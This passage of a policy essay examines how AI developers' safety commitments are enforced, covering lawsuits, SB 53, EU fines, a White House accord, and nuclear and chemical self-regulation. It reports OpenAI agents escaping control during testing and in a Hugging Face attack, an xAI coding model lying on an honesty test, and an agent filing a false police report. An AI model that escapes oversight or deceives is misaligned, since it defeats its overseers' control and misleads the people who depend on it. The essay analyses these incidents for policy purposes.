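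Like the earlier game, this argument counts only the developers' own earnings. When an accident would also hurt the public, the freedom to refuse becomes a problem. The model also assumes that developers can see each other cheat, which real rivals often can't. If every developer in a market faces the same refuser, the enforcers' response could lower everyone's standards, much as one careless rival can release Anthropic from its duties to delay.

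Enforcement is also weakened by bystanders, which keep their own promises but leave punishment to others. A cheat that races against a bystander takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback. In the simulations, cheats survived when punishing them greatly harmed the enforcer. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation instead.

### Reputation, staff and customers

Staff have imposed the most visible penalty for a broken commitment by resigning. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. The following May, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that much. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had just resigned. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a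 backseat to shiny products". Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but OpenAI disbanded the team and remained a leading AI developer.

Customers seem to care less. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts its revenue around that time at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $5 billion a quarter. In the second quarter, its revenue was more than $11.5 billion. Some customers may have left over the policy, but not enough to show in the revenue.

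xAI's framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher, who covered the case for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, thinks the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. The breach was unusually clear because both the limit and the result were numbers, but xAI suffered no obvious penalty. Most of its customers had probably never heard of the test.

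### When a broken promise counts as deception

American law treats some false promises to customers as deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for making them, but it usually can't fine the company for a first offence. It has to obtain an order before it can seek penalties, and then only if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

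The FTC has been investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law since 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the agency asked for OpenAI's public statements about its products' capabilities and risks. In 2025, the FTC also ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they enforce their own rules. Neither inquiry seems to have led to a case about a safety framework. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan makes such a case less likely because it told the FTC to check that its older investigations did not unduly burden AI innovation.

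The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that affected their choices. Few people consider a developer's capability thresholds when choosing a chatbot, but business customers might, particularly if they rely on the developer's promises about security.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.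 OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and the reports it has published since the attack. The defence that other labs have the same problem may help OpenAI against the claim that it was unusually careless, but it helps much less against the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

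IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe up to $400,000 between them. A court could also count each misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. A court order to change its testing could cost OpenAI far more than a fine if it slowed research. No court has ruled on the state's claims yet.

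A law against deception punishes a company for doing less than it promised. The company can comply by taking more care or by promising less, and promising less is cheaper. Anthropic, for example, faces less legal risk under such a law now that it has openly dropped its promise to pause. Bonta's nuisance claim avoids this weakness because it depends on the danger OpenAI created, regardless of what the company promised.

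OpenAI can't easily withdraw some of its other promises. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed before Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires OpenAI to have an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Few officials have this kind of bargaining power over a developer, and Bonta had it because OpenAI needed him to clear the restructuring.

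### Fines under state law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report a serious incident or making a materially false statement about their compliance. Only the attorney general can bring a case, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

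These fines are small next to a frontier developer's revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $1 million every 20 minutes. If breaking its framework let it release a model a week early, and this raised that week's revenue by 1%, it would take in about $5 million more. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law would still hurt it in other ways, for instance by helping the states already suing it.

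The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cyberattack capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and that OpenAI had not met this requirement. OpenAI responded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate.

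An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Bonta does not seem to have taken any public action under SB 53 over the model. If OpenAI's interpretation is right, weak testing can protect a developer from an accusation, because nobody can show that the model had the ability that would have triggered the duty.

The law also did little about the most serious incident of its first year, the attack on Hugging Face. The attack triggered no disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. In August OpenAI asked California to toughen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Fortune, 2026).

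A company can also limit what SB 53 enforces by putting its stronger promises in a separate, voluntary policy. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a framework to comply with it, which Gallagher calls "significantly thinner" than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary policy. SB 53 also does little to stop a company from withdrawing a promise that it could be punished for breaking. Even if the promise to pause had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

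### Fines in Europe and forced withdrawals

The EU's AI Act allows much larger penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If OpenAI earned as much every quarter as it did in the second, its maximum fine would be about $800 million. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It doesn't appear to have fined any developer under these powers yet.

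A forced withdrawal can cost a developer more than a fine. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare describes the case in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If those models brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, losing them for 19 days would have cost about $480 million, hundreds of times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

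The withdrawal does not seem to have been a penalty for breaking a safety commitment, but the government could presumably use the same power to punish one. The threat of this would deter developers best if they knew what would trigger it, but Nolan (2026) reported in August that the government was keeping its rules for frontier models private. A developer that doesn't know the rules may become more cautious, or may put its effort into staying on good terms with officials.

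Vaccine makers already face predictable controls on releasing their products. Han and colleagues point out that the winner of a vaccine race can't sell its product until the authorities have evidence that it followed the safety procedures. An AI developer can usually release its model and collect the reward at once. Controlling releases could therefore remove much of the reward for cheating, whereas a fine only reduces it.

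### The White House accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The company signatories were chief executives Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Zuckerberg (Meta), and OpenAI's president, Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

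Infosecurity Magazine describes the accord's four layers of control.

| Layer | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems. |
| **Internal oversight** | Give a team the job of checking that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. |
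| **External review** | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls. |
| **Board oversight** | Have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems. |

The accord set no deadlines or penalties. Business Standard reports that it also did not create a common auditor or choose a single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Their December pledges added dates for some of the work, but no penalty for missing them.

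In Han and colleagues' model, an agreement like this attracts cheaters because every company has made a promise but none has agreed to punish those that break it. If an auditor finds a serious fault, its report goes to a committee of the company's own board, and news accounts of the accord mention no duty to tell the other signatories. The accord could still help a state sue a company for deception, since a signed public promise is easier to prove than a vague one. The four layers could also still be turned into law.

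### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves, with mixed results. American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to adopt codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. At first they reported their own progress, without outside audits, and the association did not expel companies that did badly.

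*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. The comparison adjusted for each plant's size, type of business and how toxic its emissions were. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. The programme had also attracted companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. The whole industry was getting cleaner at the time, so a member could truthfully report progress without having done anything extra.

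Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that the program reduced the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. AI companies may show a similar pattern, since OpenAI paused after its own security failures.

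American nuclear operators built a stronger system after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect every plant about once every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other operators. INPO grades each plant and shares the results with the operators' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. Insurers also consider the grades.

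Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, as Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's management, and the company's top executives soon left.

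Unplanned automatic shutdowns of American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to almost none by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and there were no non-members to compare with. The system has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

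| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear peer inspection | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | The company itself | INPO teams that include other operators' staff | The company, and an auditor it hires |
| **Who hears about a bad result** | The trade association, if the company reports it | The chief executives of other operators | A committee of the company's board |
| **What the company risks** | Very little | Embarrassment, more expensive insurance and a shutdown by the regulator | Nothing specified |

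Nuclear operators also had better reasons than chemical companies to punish one another. An accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all operators, while a small chemical company could often expect the public to blame someone else. Federal law makes every nuclear operator contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible operator's insurance. Most operators at the time had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing what they knew.

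Like nuclear operators, AI companies can all face new laws after one company's accident. But they compete for the same customers, so each has a reason to hide its methods and exaggerate its rivals' faults. Insurance may not help much. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to a lawsuit by four advocacy groups. AI companies could copy the nuclear industry's shared liability without an insurer by agreeing that all of them will pay part of the damage if one has a disaster, which would give each a direct financial interest in the others' safety.

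### Firms that never promised anything

A developer that makes no promises can avoid most claims for deception and has less of a safety reputation to lose. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F for both testing and its framework, but the company had not published a framework, so it could not be accused of breaking one. In Han and colleagues' model, developers that refuse to commit face no punishment, and the only thing that discourages them is that enforcers stop being careful too.

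California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that doesn't can be fined. However, a company can meet that duty with a weak framework. The EU's AI Act goes further because its main duties apply to a company whether or not it has signed a voluntary code. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

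A company that promised nothing can also be held liable under general law on dangerous conduct. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). To prove negligence, the state has to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, whether or not it had promised to. Other companies' frameworks could affect what counts as reasonable care. If most frontier developers run a particular test before release, a court may be more willing to find that a company was careless to skip it.

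Four advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies to stop harmful conduct before it leads to a disaster. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that none of these developers has a reliable way to control its models, citing incidents such as an agent submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups are asking for court orders, not damages, so a win could change how all five developers work. But private groups that sue under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property themselves, which is difficult when most of the harm has not happened yet.

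These laws are hardest to use against a foreign developer that publishes its weights. American and European authorities can fine a company that does business in their markets, and they can stop local cloud providers from offering its model. But a company with no staff, assets or sales there may ignore a fine. The authorities also can't recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded.
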